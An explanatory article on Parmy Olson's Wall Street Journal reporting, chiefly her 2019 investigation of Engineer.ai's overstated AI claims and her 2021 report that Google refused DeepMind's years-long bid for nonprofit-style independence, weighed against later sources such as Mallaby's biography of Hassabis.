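# Parmy Olson's Wall Street Journal reporting on DeepMind and artificial intelligence

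## Olson's years at the Journal and the DeepMind she covered

Parmy Olson is a technology journalist and author who works in London. She reported on technology for The Wall Street Journal for two years before joining Bloomberg Opinion as a columnist in 2021. At the Journal, she reported in 2019 that the startup Engineer.ai overstated its use of artificial intelligence, and revealed in May 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving more autonomy to DeepMind, its AI lab in London. DeepMind and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are the main subjects of her 2024 book *Supremacy*.

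### From Forbes to the Journal to Bloomberg

Olson worked at Forbes for more than thirteen years before she moved to the Journal. According to Roush (2019), in *WSJ hires Forbes reporter Olson in London*, she joined Forbes in October 2005 as a markets reporter, later ran the London bureau with a team of three, and finished as a senior technology reporter covering AI, privacy, digital health and robotics. Her first book, *We Are Anonymous* (2012), is about the hacker collective Anonymous and its offshoot LulzSec. According to her publisher's biography, Pan Macmillan's *Parmy Olson*, she began writing about AI in 2016.

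Olson worked at the Journal from April 2019 until about the summer of 2021, and the DeepMind report came near the end of that period. Two staff memos support these dates. On 27 February 2019, Jamie Heller, the paper's business editor, told colleagues that Olson would start in London in April and write about technology and cybersecurity; Roush (2019), in *WSJ corp team makes changes, has openings*, printed the memo in full. On 27 July 2021, David Shipley, who ran Bloomberg Opinion, announced her as its new technology columnist in London; Roush (2021), in *Bloomberg Opinion adds three new staffers*, published that memo the next day. Her exact last day at the Journal is not public, but she was writing for Bloomberg by September 2021. Some online biographies are out of date and still list the Journal as her employer.

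Heller's memo also mentioned one of Olson's last Forbes articles, which had exposed insiders' worries about a British healthcare app's AI-generated diagnoses. Heller credited the article with prompting closer attention from regulators. Olson therefore came to the Journal with some practice at getting people inside a company to talk about an AI product their employer was promoting.

TEDxManchester's *Parmy Olson*, a biography from her years at the Journal, lists her subjects as government crackdowns on big technology companies, the overselling of AI, surveillance, and the use of AI by fraudsters. Her 2019 report on Engineer.ai dealt with overselling. On surveillance, she reported in August 2020 on companies selling software that guesses a person's race from a photograph of the face. JL (2020) reposted part of that report on a business blog the same month, in *The Reason Race Detection Software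 Use Is Growing*. This software sorts people into groups, whereas face recognition tries to identify an individual. According to *Race Recognition*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Journal found more than a dozen companies marketing it. One, Spectrico, said billboard companies combined its software with gaze tracking to learn which groups looked at their advertisements.

In 2021 Olson also reported on fraud, describing how criminals fool facial recognition systems with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) and so-called Frankenstein faces. She covered possible defences too, including training the systems on a wider range of altered faces, as IAPP's *Exploring the rise in facial recognition fraud* summarised. In May 2021, the month of the DeepMind report, she profiled Foxglove, a legal campaign group.

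DeepMind was therefore one of many subjects Olson covered. The memo announcing her arrival formally assigned Alphabet, Google's parent company, to Rob Copeland in San Francisco. DeepMind fell between the two assignments because it was an Alphabet business in Olson's city and in her field. Porchlight Books' *Parmy Olson*, a biography for book buyers, nevertheless singles out her Journal investigations of companies that exaggerated their AI and her being first to report DeepMind's secret effort to spin out of Google (to become a separate or semi-independent company). The claim that she was first is promotional copy and should be read narrowly, because a good deal about the struggle for control of DeepMind had been published two years earlier.

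### DeepMind, its sale and its losses

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. The AI systems in everyday use at the time could do only the specific job they were built for, such as transcribing speech or recognising objects in a photograph. DeepMind became famous for game-playing programs, especially AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hassabis ran the lab throughout Olson's reporting. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that he remained chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge.

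Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but published figures for the price vary. BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) gives £400 million, Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* gives $500 million, and The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, relaying a CNBC story, gives "a reported" $600 million. At the exchange rate of early 2014, £400 million was roughly $660 million, which is closer to $600 million than to $500 million.

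DeepMind's founders attached conditions to the sale. Google had to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee the lab's work, and nobody could use DeepMind's AI for military or intelligence purposes, according to Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?*. Silicon UK described DeepMind's efforts to create an independent ethics board as slow, and in May 2021, seven years after the sale, The Verge wrote that the board's nature, scope and membership had always been unclear.

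In 2015 Google's leaders created Alphabet, a holding company that owns Google and, through it, DeepMind. The reorganisation was meant to give Alphabet's businesses more separate identities. The lab already thought of itself as separate, and its leaders began negotiating for a more independent structure that same year.

They did so while depending on their owner for money. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, another CNBC story, reported losses of £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, based on the accounts DeepMind filed at Companies House, the British company register. BusinessLIVE reported from the same accounts that revenue grew quickly, from £102.8 million in 2018 to £265.5 million in 2019. But adding the 2019 revenue and loss gives costs of about £740 million, including £468 million for staff and related expenses at a lab of around 1,000 people.

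The accounts also show that in 2019 Alphabet's Google Ireland unit waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind, more than two years of losses at the 2019 rate, and that DeepMind's parent committed to fund it for at least one more year. In return, DeepMind's research had improved battery life on Android phones and cut energy use in Google's data centres, though The Verge judged the financial benefit unclear. Because DeepMind relied on this funding, it could not easily leave its owner. Its leverage came from its researchers, whose skills were scarce, and from whatever terms it had secured in writing when it was sold.

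### What was public before 2021

The journalist Hal Hodson gave the most detailed account of those written terms in *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence*, published in The Economist's magazine *1843* in March 2019. The article described the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract the two companies signed in the year before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's summary, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and placed any AGI that DeepMind might build, "whenever it may be created", under the sole control of an ethics board.

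If that is accurate, Google signed a remarkable agreement. A buyer normally controls whatever the company it acquires goes on to invent, but Google had apparently paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a lab and agreed in advance to give up control of the one invention the lab existed to make. Hodson's source insisted that the board was not cosmetic and that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

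The retellings differ on how far the arrangement went. 9to5Google wrote that the board had control of any AGI, while The Verge later summarised The Economist's report as saying that the board had ownership. An owner can sell or license a technology, whereas a body with control may only be able to decide how others use it. A bar on unilateral action by Google is weaker than either, since it leaves room for a deal that both sides accept. Ownership is also the hardest of these to reconcile with a committee, because a board that is not itself a company or a trust cannot ordinarily own anything. It would need a legal entity behind it, and none of the retellings identifies one.

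They also disagree about who sat on the board. 9to5Google said the membership was unknown and repeated a rumour that it included all three founders. Futurism, a science and technology news site, stated as fact that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board. 9to5Google's account is safer to rely on, because three founders could still be outvoted, and without a list of members nobody outside could tell which side had the majority.

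Hodson also reported on a dispute over DeepMind's health division, which the lab had started in 2016 to help hospitals run more smoothly and to monitor patients' vital signs. Two years later Google announced its own division, Google Health, and absorbed DeepMind's into it with little notice to the lab or its partner hospitals, according to Futurism's summary. Staff were angry. The episode suggests a limit to the 2014 terms, because the clause about AGI protected a technology that nobody had yet built and did not stop Google from moving a working team and its products. Some of Hodson's sources doubted that DeepMind would ever reach AGI, in which case the strongest protection in the contract would never have come into force.

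More signs of strain emerged in August 2019. Turner and Bergen (2019) reported for Bloomberg, in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, that Suleyman had gone on leave after controversy over some of the projects he led. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied division and was one of its best-known public faces. One controversy concerned the data of patients in Britain's National Health Service. The next day, Sifted's *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave from AI lab* (2019) asked whether the move signalled a rift between DeepMind and Google.

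By the end of 2019, an attentive reader could have known that DeepMind had negotiated unusual protections, that Google had taken over one of its divisions despite them, and that people in the London technology world suspected a falling-out. The accounts of Hodson's article do not mention talks about a new legal structure for the whole lab, which Olson later reported.

### Reading a report built on unnamed sources

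Hodson's central claims came from people he did not name, and Olson's 2021 report also relied on unnamed sources. Journalists almost always know who such sources are but agree not to publish their names. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* distinguishes them from sources whose identity the newsroom does not know. A tip from an unknown source is only a starting point for reporting.

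Editors usually vet the use of anonymous sources. *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025) explained that only certain senior editors can approve it at NPR, the American public radio network. They ask whether the information is important and unavailable any other way, whether the person is in a position to know it, and whether they could lose their job or face something worse if named. Hodson's sources had signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Futurism, so they had an obvious reason to stay anonymous. The agreements are also weak evidence that the sources had been close enough to the business to know its secrets.

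The Journal's stock phrase for its sources is "people familiar with the matter". A writer who had once worked at the paper argued in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Journal’s Many Anonymice* that it was probably more willing than any other major outlet to use unnamed sources. The piece criticized a rival critic's word count and was written years before Olson arrived, so it isn't evidence about her work in particular. The phrase tells a reader little, because "familiar" could describe a negotiator in the room or a colleague who heard about the meeting afterwards.

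News Literacy Matters, a teaching site at the City University of New York, uses a 2019 Washington Post report on a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump as a model of how to use anonymous sources. The reporters explained why their sources wanted anonymity, described them closely enough to show they had access, and got a named member of Congress to confirm that the complaint existed. Hodson's account of the contract does less well by that standard. In 9to5Google's summary, both the agreement and the claim about its legal force come from one "person familiar with the transaction". The contract was not public, and one well-placed person can be right but can also have an interest in making the founders' protections sound stronger than they were.

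Suleyman's leave was a better test of the unnamed sources, because named parties eventually responded. A later Journal report, citing people familiar with the matter, said he had lost most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied staff. The next day Google and DeepMind confirmed to CNBC that staff had raised concerns, that an outside lawyer had looked into them and that Suleyman was no longer managing large teams. Suleyman told the Journal that he had driven people too hard, and apologised. So the unnamed sources were right about the substance, and the talk of a rift in August 2019 had missed at least part of the explanation. The lawyer's conclusions are still unknown because both companies declined to disclose them.

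## The 2019 report that Engineer.ai overstated its AI

Four months after Olson joined the Journal, she and her colleague Newley Purnell investigated Engineer.ai, a startup in London and Los Angeles that made mobile apps to order. Their article, *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*, went online on 14 August 2019. Engineer.ai said AI largely automated its work, but several current and former employees told the reporters that the company was exaggerating to attract customers and investors.

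### What Engineer.ai claimed

Customers used a menu on the company's website to pick existing apps, such as Uber's or Facebook's, that resembled the one they wanted. Engineer.ai said it then built the new app largely automatically, faster and more cheaply than ordinary developers could. It called this "human-assisted AI". According to Slashdot's *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*, a long excerpt from the Journal article, the company raised $29.5 million in 2018. The investors included Deepcore, owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, and Lakestar, an early backer of Facebook and Airbnb.

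The founder and chief executive, Sachin Dev Duggal, made stronger claims at an event in New Delhi in 2018, where he presented an AI called Natasha and said that ordering an app from it was as easy as ordering a pizza. "Majority of the work is done by AI," he said, while more than 26,000 engineers around the world added the missing pieces. He also said that AI had done 82% of the work on the event's app in under an hour and that human engineers had needed five weeks for the rest, according to The Next Web's *This startup’s ‘AI’ to build your apps is just a bunch of human devs* (2019). In Inc42's *AI-Driven Or Sham?*, the 82% refers instead to the apps the company built in 2017.

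Even in the smaller version, 82% cannot be a share of the labour. One engineer works about 200 hours in five ordinary weeks, so the machine's hour would be roughly half a percent of the total. The figure makes more sense as a share of the finished code or features, much of which the company could have copied from earlier projects. Duggal later said something similar in remarks quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Should Engineer.Ai Be Blamed For Exaggerated Claims?*. He put duplicated code at about 60% of a traditional software product and said that a machine produced the reusable part. Reusing code saves time and money, but programmers were doing it long before anyone described it as AI.

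### The evidence against the claims

Purnell and Olson drew on company documents and several people familiar with the business, including current and former staff. This evidence indicated that Engineer.ai did not use AI to assemble code and that engineers in India and elsewhere did most of that work. According to The Next Web's summary, their sources also said that the company, founded in 2016, had started building its AI only in the previous two months and was at least a year away from using it in its main service.

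The reporters also asked the company where it used AI. A spokesperson said that its website calculated prices and timelines automatically, partly with natural language processing (software that interprets ordinary written language), and that a decision tree (a branching series of choices) assigned tasks to developers. Employees said that conventional software calculated the prices, that the company had no natural language processing, and that a decision tree was not AI. According to Inc42, the company could point to only one senior employee with AI expertise and said such people were hard to hire.

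Crnkovic-Friis, an outside expert, was more charitable, explaining that many startups need human engineers to handle thousands of customer requests before they have enough data to automate anything. But employees said that Engineer.ai had not collected that data, so its engineers' work was not helping it move toward automation.

One named critic, former chief business officer Robert Holdheim, sued in Los Angeles in February 2019, alleging that the company had fired him after he confronted Duggal about misuse of funds. According to The Next Web, Duggal responded that every startup "exaggerates to get funding" and that the money then pays for the technology. The Next Web's summary does not make clear whether he said this to Holdheim or to the Journal. If the quotation comes from the lawsuit, it is one side's recollection of a private conversation and deserves less weight than the documents.

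### Why customers could not tell

Customers could not have told from using the product whether people or software had built their apps. They expected to wait weeks for an app, and one coded by hand looks the same as one assembled by a program. The payroll would not have helped much either, because Engineer.ai had almost 200 people of its own but drew its developers from more than 100 outside firms, which it called Capacity Partners. The part customers could watch, the instant price and timeline on the website, really was automatic.

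The phrase "human-assisted AI" also made the claim vague. It suggests that AI does the job and people help, but it could describe almost any mixture of the two. Duggal could fairly say that he had always disclosed that humans were involved, but outsiders could not see how much of the work the humans did.

### The company's reply

Duggal published an open letter and a long rebuttal, *#BuilderPromise*. "We've never claimed to automate software development," he wrote, and he said fully automatic programming was at least seven years away. He said Engineer.ai used AI to remove the repetitive parts of building software and did not sell AI itself. A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) helped to set prices, other software matched developers to projects, and facial recognition checked that the person at the keyboard was the one assigned. About 1% of customers had specified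 and bought an app without speaking to anyone at the company. All three investors the Journal contacted had expressed confidence in the company.

He also objected to the reporters' methods. He wrote that the company had offered to meet them six times, and that they had neither accepted nor shown it the documents. He added that they had asked it to discuss trade secrets on the record by phone while it was preparing patent applications, and had then left out many of its answers.

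Duggal essentially conceded the Journal's point about who wrote the code. He insisted that the company had never hidden its human developers, but he did not say that AI assembled the apps. His claim that he never promised automation is hard to reconcile with his telling an audience that AI did most of the work. The rebuttal does not mention the 82% figure or directly address the allegation that work on the AI had begun only two months earlier.

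Duggal had a better case on pricing. He described a small two-layer neural network that estimated the inputs to a pricing formula, while employees said no such system existed. Only an inspection of the software could have settled this. He said the company had offered to show the reporters how it worked, but in off-the-record meetings, so they could not have published what they saw. They might still have learned enough to judge whose account was right, but Duggal said they did not accept the offer. The reporters' refusal to hand over documents is easier to defend, because internal documents can reveal who leaked them.

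Much of the rest of Duggal's response did not address whether the company had overstated its AI. The investors' statements bear on whether investors felt deceived, and these investors had a stake in the company's reputation. The 1% figure describes how customers bought apps, not how anyone built them. Under the heading "Where is the AI?", Duggal even described replacing a machine-learning model with Holt-Winters, a classical statistical forecasting method. He also complained that none of the sites repeating the story had contacted the company, although The Next Web told its readers that it had done so.

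### Collapse as Builder.ai

Engineer.ai, later renamed Builder.ai, raised $445 million in total, according to Sifted, including a $250 million round in May 2023, with Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the backers. More than $400 million of that came after the Journal article, so the reporting did not put investors off for long. At its peak the company was worth about $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025).

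A dispute about sales brought the company down. Duggal lost his job as chief executive in early 2025 as investors began to suspect inflated figures, according to Bloomberg's *‘Entrepreneur of the Year’ Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025). While seeking an emergency loan in 2024, the company had told lenders to expect sales of $220 million that year. Actual sales were about $50 million, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). The lenders seized most of the company's cash. It announced insolvency proceedings in May 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in early June.

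The revision to 2023 sales is harder to explain as an honest mistake than a missed forecast, because those sales were supposed to have happened already. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #137*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut its 2023 total from $180 million to roughly $45 million in provisional accounts. One explanation, from Bloomberg's sources, is that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian social media company, had billed each other for nearly equal amounts. Such an arrangement can raise both companies' reported sales while bringing in almost no money for either. In Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*, VerSe's co-founder Umang Bedi called the allegations "baseless and false" and denied that VerSe had paid for services it did not receive.

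Before the bankruptcy, federal prosecutors in New York asked for the company's accounting policies and a list of its customers, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). Combs (2025) reported in The National that some current and former staff had also received subpoenas. As of April 2026, no charges had been reported from the American investigation, according to Laffaz's *India’s ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026).

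The complaint in that headline comes from India's Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime. It accuses Duggal of benefiting from money siphoned out of the electronics group Videocon, partly through his earlier company Nivio. The alleged payments began in 2008, eight years before Engineer.ai was founded. No court had yet accepted the complaint when Laffaz reported it, and Duggal's representative called the charges baseless. Neither the Indian case nor what is known of the American inquiry addresses whether Engineer.ai exaggerated its AI in 2019.

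### The 700 engineers

As the company failed, a more dramatic story spread online that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, repeated the story, then retracted it on 12 June 2025 after interviewing former Builder.ai engineers. The Financial Times had traced it to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer shared it with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers, and news outlets picked it up from there.

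The former engineers told Orosz that about 15 people had built Natasha CodeGen, a code generator that ran on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Given a task, it planned the steps, wrote tests, generated code and submitted the result only if the tests passed. Separately, Builder.ai paid outsourcing firms for 500 to 1,000 developers in countries including Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine and India, who worked on customers' apps. Orosz thinks the number 700 probably came from this workforce.

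His sources feared for their careers, so they had reason to defend their work. But the impersonation story is also implausible. A person posing as a code generator would need many minutes for each answer, and by 2024 the easiest way to speed that person up would have been to give them a real AI model. ITPro's *‘The latest example of FOMO investing’* also found little evidence for the claim, which the company disputed. Yet *AI Business Trickery*, a blog post from January 2026, still described Natasha as about 700 Indian developers behaving like bots.

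Purnell and Olson had reported that people wrote most of the code for apps that customers received weeks later. They did not describe anyone impersonating a chatbot. Orosz's correction therefore does not contradict their finding, and his chronology supports it. Builder.ai announced its code generator in December 2023, more than four years after employees told the Journal that AI was not assembling the code. The generator arrived well ahead of Duggal's seven-year estimate because of language models that other companies had built.

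Even careful writers blur the two periods. In *Artificial Intelligence and Fraud*, Breault (2025) warned fellow bankruptcy lawyers that Builder.ai's AI was reportedly the work of human engineers, citing the 2019 article. The citation is accurate for 2019, but a reader could easily think it describes the company when it went bankrupt.

### How the reporters worked

Purnell later moved to Bloomberg too, and shared the byline on its May 2025 story about VerSe. Olson does not appear to have written about the collapse. She had returned to the wider subject in October 2021, soon after joining Bloomberg, with *Much ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Is Still People Behind a Screen*. The article described CamFind, an app that identified objects in photographs. In 2015 the app relied mostly on contract workers in the Philippines, who typed what they saw, while its publicity referred to deep learning. The article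 did not mention Engineer.ai, but it cited a 2019 analysis by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which found no evidence of AI in 40% of Europe's supposed AI startups and estimated that the label could raise a company's funding by as much as 50%.

For the Engineer.ai article, Olson and Purnell took a public claim specific enough to check and compared it with internal documents and employees' accounts. They also asked people who knew the company's systems about its explanations, and counted its AI specialists. This approach worked best for establishing who wrote the code, because the documents, several employees and eventually Duggal's own reply agreed. It worked less well for the pricing software, where readers had only the company's word against that of unnamed employees.

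How the two divided the work is not public. Duggal's rebuttal refers to the reporter in one exchange as "he", so Purnell evidently handled some of the correspondence. In that exchange, the Journal doubted that Duggal had worked at Deutsche Bank at 17, and by his account it took copies of his emails from 2001 to 2005 to resolve this.

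## The 2021 report that DeepMind sought autonomy and was refused

In May 2021 Olson reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence. Outsiders could check little of this at the time because the two companies had negotiated in private. The best test of her report came from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis by Sebastian Mallaby, a former Economist journalist now at the Council on Foreign Relations. One chapter covers Hassabis's attempts to get DeepMind out of Google.

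### What Olson reported

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that its talks with Google about autonomy were over. Its founders had suggested giving the lab the legal structure of a nonprofit. According to people familiar with the plans, they reasoned that no single corporation should control the kind of powerful AI they were researching. Google answered that this made no sense after it had spent so much on the lab. The Verge summarised these points in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

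Olson also reported that a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. She later identified it on Twitter as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. In the article, she did not say what had happened to the ethics board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind. The council could stop a reckless project, but it was a poor check on Google because most of its members worked there.

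The date of Google's decision is slightly uncertain. The Wall Street Journal wrote in the note to its podcast *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* that Google had ended the talks "last month", meaning April. The Verge dated only the announcement to staff, and Google may have decided well before then.

DeepMind did not deny the story. A spokesperson told The Verge that "of course" the lab had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group", and that it still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". This confirms that there were talks about structure, but makes them sound like a search for the best arrangement inside Alphabet rather than an attempt to escape control by a single company. "Operational autonomy" normally means freedom to run day-to-day affairs. DeepMind could have had plenty of that while Google kept the final say over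 anything the lab invented, which was what the founders had wanted to change.

### The inquiry into Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman, one of the founders behind the push for independence, had left the lab by the time the talks ended. The Journal's report on the bullying complaints against him appeared in January 2021. Citations list Rob Copeland, the paper's Alphabet reporter, as its author, so it can't confidently be attributed to Olson.

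Google and DeepMind said that Suleyman had undergone professional training and now worked at Google as an "individual contributor" on AI policy, according to The Standard. An unnamed source told CNBC that a member of the panel reviewing DeepMind's healthcare work had received some of the complaints. In August, Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) reported on an Insider investigation that described years of complaints about bullying and public humiliation. At least two incidents had reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. Suleyman was by then two steps below Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a more senior position than the companies' description of his job suggested.

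Suleyman had also led DeepMind's ethics work, so DeepMind lost an advocate of outside oversight as well as a negotiator when he left. None of this reporting connects the complaints with Google's refusal.

### Mallaby's account of the talks

Mallaby describes a longer and more serious negotiation than a request followed by a refusal. One proposal was for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either company would have needed two of the independents for a majority. This fits the reasoning Olson reported, because neither Alphabet nor DeepMind's founders would have controlled the technology alone. Much would have depended on who chose the independents.

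In 2016 the plan reached a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding outline of a deal. Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's future. Hassabis and Suleyman also looked for money elsewhere and persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on the biography.

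One person's billion-dollar pledge would have covered only about a year of DeepMind's spending at its 2019 level. An independent DeepMind would also have lacked its own computing power, and would probably have rented machines from Google or one of its competitors. At a launch event for the book, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled that Elon Musk had tried to buy DeepMind before Google did, and that Hassabis had pointed out that Musk lacked serious computing power.

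The founders wanted DeepMind to become a company limited by guarantee, a legal form common among British nonprofits. Such a company has no shares and pays no dividends, and its members promise a small sum towards its debts if it closes. The founders liked this form because nobody could buy the company by buying its shares. Google would have had to give up its shares in a lab it had paid for and get any future return through contracts, such as licences to use DeepMind's research.

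Staff had learned of the plan by 2017, at a meeting in Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands. The following year the two sides were discussing terms worth $15 billion over ten years. The total was fifteen times Hoffman's pledge, and the annual average of $1.5 billion was about 1.5 times the lab's total costs in 2019.

Mallaby's chronology confirms the core of Olson's report, that the talks went on for years and the founders wanted a nonprofit structure. The nonprofit structure is the most telling match because it is a particular kind of legal entity, and a rumour about tension with Google could easily have produced only a vague story about "more freedom". The meeting at Aviemore also explains why DeepMind had to tell its staff that the talks were over, as Olson reported, since staff had known about them for years.

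Mallaby mostly adds detail about how close the plan came to happening. A term sheet, an outside pledge and a ten-year budget suggest that Google considered it for quite some time. Readers of the 2021 coverage could reasonably have pictured idealistic founders asking for something that no owner would seriously consider.

### Why Google refused

Olson reported that Google objected because of the money it had already spent, while Mallaby reported that its objection was strategic. If money was the obstacle, an outside investor could have helped by repaying Google or taking over future losses. But if Google refused because it believed its whole business would come to depend on AI, no realistic payment would have been enough.

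The $15 billion under discussion in 2018 favours the strategic explanation. Alphabet is the only party in either account that could plausibly have supplied that sum, and a company prepared to discuss it was not refusing simply because DeepMind was expensive. Later events also support this explanation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google relied on DeepMind to help it catch up, which would have been much harder if the lab had been independent.

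Olson's version could still be right. Pichai raised the strategic objection years before the talks ended, and the cost may have become the main argument later, as losses passed £470 million a year. The two objections overlap, because Google had spent the money expecting to need the technology, and under the founders' plan it would have kept paying while losing its ownership. "We have spent too much" may have been a politer way to tell researchers that their employer wanted to keep what they made, though this is a guess that only the people in those conversations could confirm.

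### From the 2018 terms to April 2021

The record is least detailed for the years just before the talks ended. A deal that had looked possible failed at some point between the 2018 terms and the announcement in April 2021, but neither Olson's report nor Mallaby's chronology shows exactly when.

According to Axios, lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go. The talks began in 2015 and formally ended in 2021, so the intensive work took up only about half of that time. If it started around the 2016 term sheet, it was over by about 2019, and the talks had made no progress for some time before the 2021 announcement.

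Suleyman went on leave in the summer of 2019 and joined Google that December. The same month, Larry Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai, who had called AI central to Google, took over while continuing to run Google. DeepMind could no longer appeal to a parent company led by someone other than Pichai.

DeepMind's accounts are weaker evidence. The funding promise for 2019 guaranteed only one more year and gave no sign of a ten-year settlement. But auditors routinely want assurance that a loss-making company can pay its bills for the next twelve months, so a one-year promise doesn't rule out a longer plan.

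The timing suggests that the plan lost momentum in 2019, well before staff heard that it had failed, but a single memo dated 2020 could overturn that inference.

### Olson's sources and Mallaby's access

Mallaby had access that newspaper reporters almost never get. He told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that he had spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis, perhaps thirty-five, and had spoken to about a hundred other people inside and outside DeepMind. His book took nearly four years. Olson identified her sources to readers only as "people familiar with those plans", a version of the Journal's stock phrase for unnamed sources.

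That access might have tempted Mallaby to soften an embarrassing chapter. He plainly likes Hassabis and let him read and comment on the draft, though he said he had not promised to change anything. The risk seems to have been small for the spin-out, because Hassabis "didn't like it" when Mallaby wrote about the attempts to leave, so he was probably not keen to promote the story. His dislike is weaker evidence that the chapter is right about motives and private conversations, where Mallaby depended on people remembering events from six or more years earlier.

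Olson's article appeared within weeks of the news that DeepMind would not get independence. Her sources therefore had fresher memories than Mallaby's, but those who had hoped for independence may have had a grievance. Her account of why Google refused probably came from DeepMind's side, since a Google executive would have had little reason to describe the refusal so bluntly. This could explain why it differs from the account by Mallaby, who had years to ask about Google's thinking.

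The two accounts aren't fully independent either. Mallaby started work after Olson's article came out, and her book appeared while he was still writing, so he could have drawn on her reporting. But his hundred interviews and his different explanation for the refusal suggest that he did more than repeat her. Their agreement is strong evidence for the form of the proposed company and the length of the talks. Olson remains the main source for exactly when the talks ended and for the role of the Advanced Technology Review Council.

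### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis later came to see the governance talks as futile and to believe that influence inside Google protects safety better than a special legal structure would. This view suited him, since he had lost the negotiation and kept his job, but it is still worth considering. In 2015 DeepMind had no close rival, so a board that slowed the lab down might have slowed the whole field. Once several companies were building similar systems, a cautious DeepMind could simply have fallen behind.

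Mallaby made a version of this argument at the launch. If one or two labs are safe and the other eight are not, he said, the world is no safer, so governments have to impose standards on all of them. Meanwhile, a lab leader who resigns loses influence. Hassabis had used his in 2023 to suggest that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, host an international conference on AI safety and invite China. The conference took place at Bletchley Park that autumn, though Mallaby conceded that it produced no concrete result.

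Google's money also let DeepMind's scientists pursue research for years without worrying much about revenue. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about four years. According to a review of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis already disliked fundraising enough at the time of the original sale to give up significant control.

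Google's recent military work is the best evidence against the verdict. In February 2025 the company removed from its AI principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May, staff in London launched a union drive. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in June after months of internal advocacy failed. A departing researcher's post, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, also objected to Google's work for the American immigration authorities.

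These people had tried to influence decisions from the inside and failed. They had much less power than Hassabis, who may have won arguments that the public never heard about. Mallaby thinks Hassabis prefers to choose his moments and act behind the scenes. But private influence is almost impossible to assess because outsiders see only the decisions. On military use, those decisions went against the conditions DeepMind's founders had set when they sold the lab.

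That reversal is also a problem for the founders' original plan, because the ban on military use was a written condition and that was evidently not enough. The more natural conclusion is that written protections need someone outside the company with the power to enforce them, not that they are worthless, as Hassabis concludes. The board with three independent members was meant to provide that enforcement.

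Nobody can know whether an independent DeepMind would have refused a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and still signed a similar deal. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Mallaby called this a principled stand but doubted that it had made the world safer. Independence would have given DeepMind the choice to refuse, though refusing might have had serious consequences for the company.

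### The 2023 merger and the 2026 change of leadership

On 20 April 2023, almost exactly two years after DeepMind's staff heard that the talks were over, Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its AI research team in California, which tied DeepMind more closely to the rest of the company (Google DeepMind, 2023). Smith wrote in Sifted that the lab had operated largely independently until then, which lends some support to DeepMind's 2021 claim of "operational autonomy".

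Hassabis became head of the combined unit. In a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind, he promised greater speed, simpler decisions and close work with Google's product teams. He also announced a new scientific board to oversee research, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, with members from across the merged organisations. The note contained nothing about independent members or limits on what Google could do with the results.

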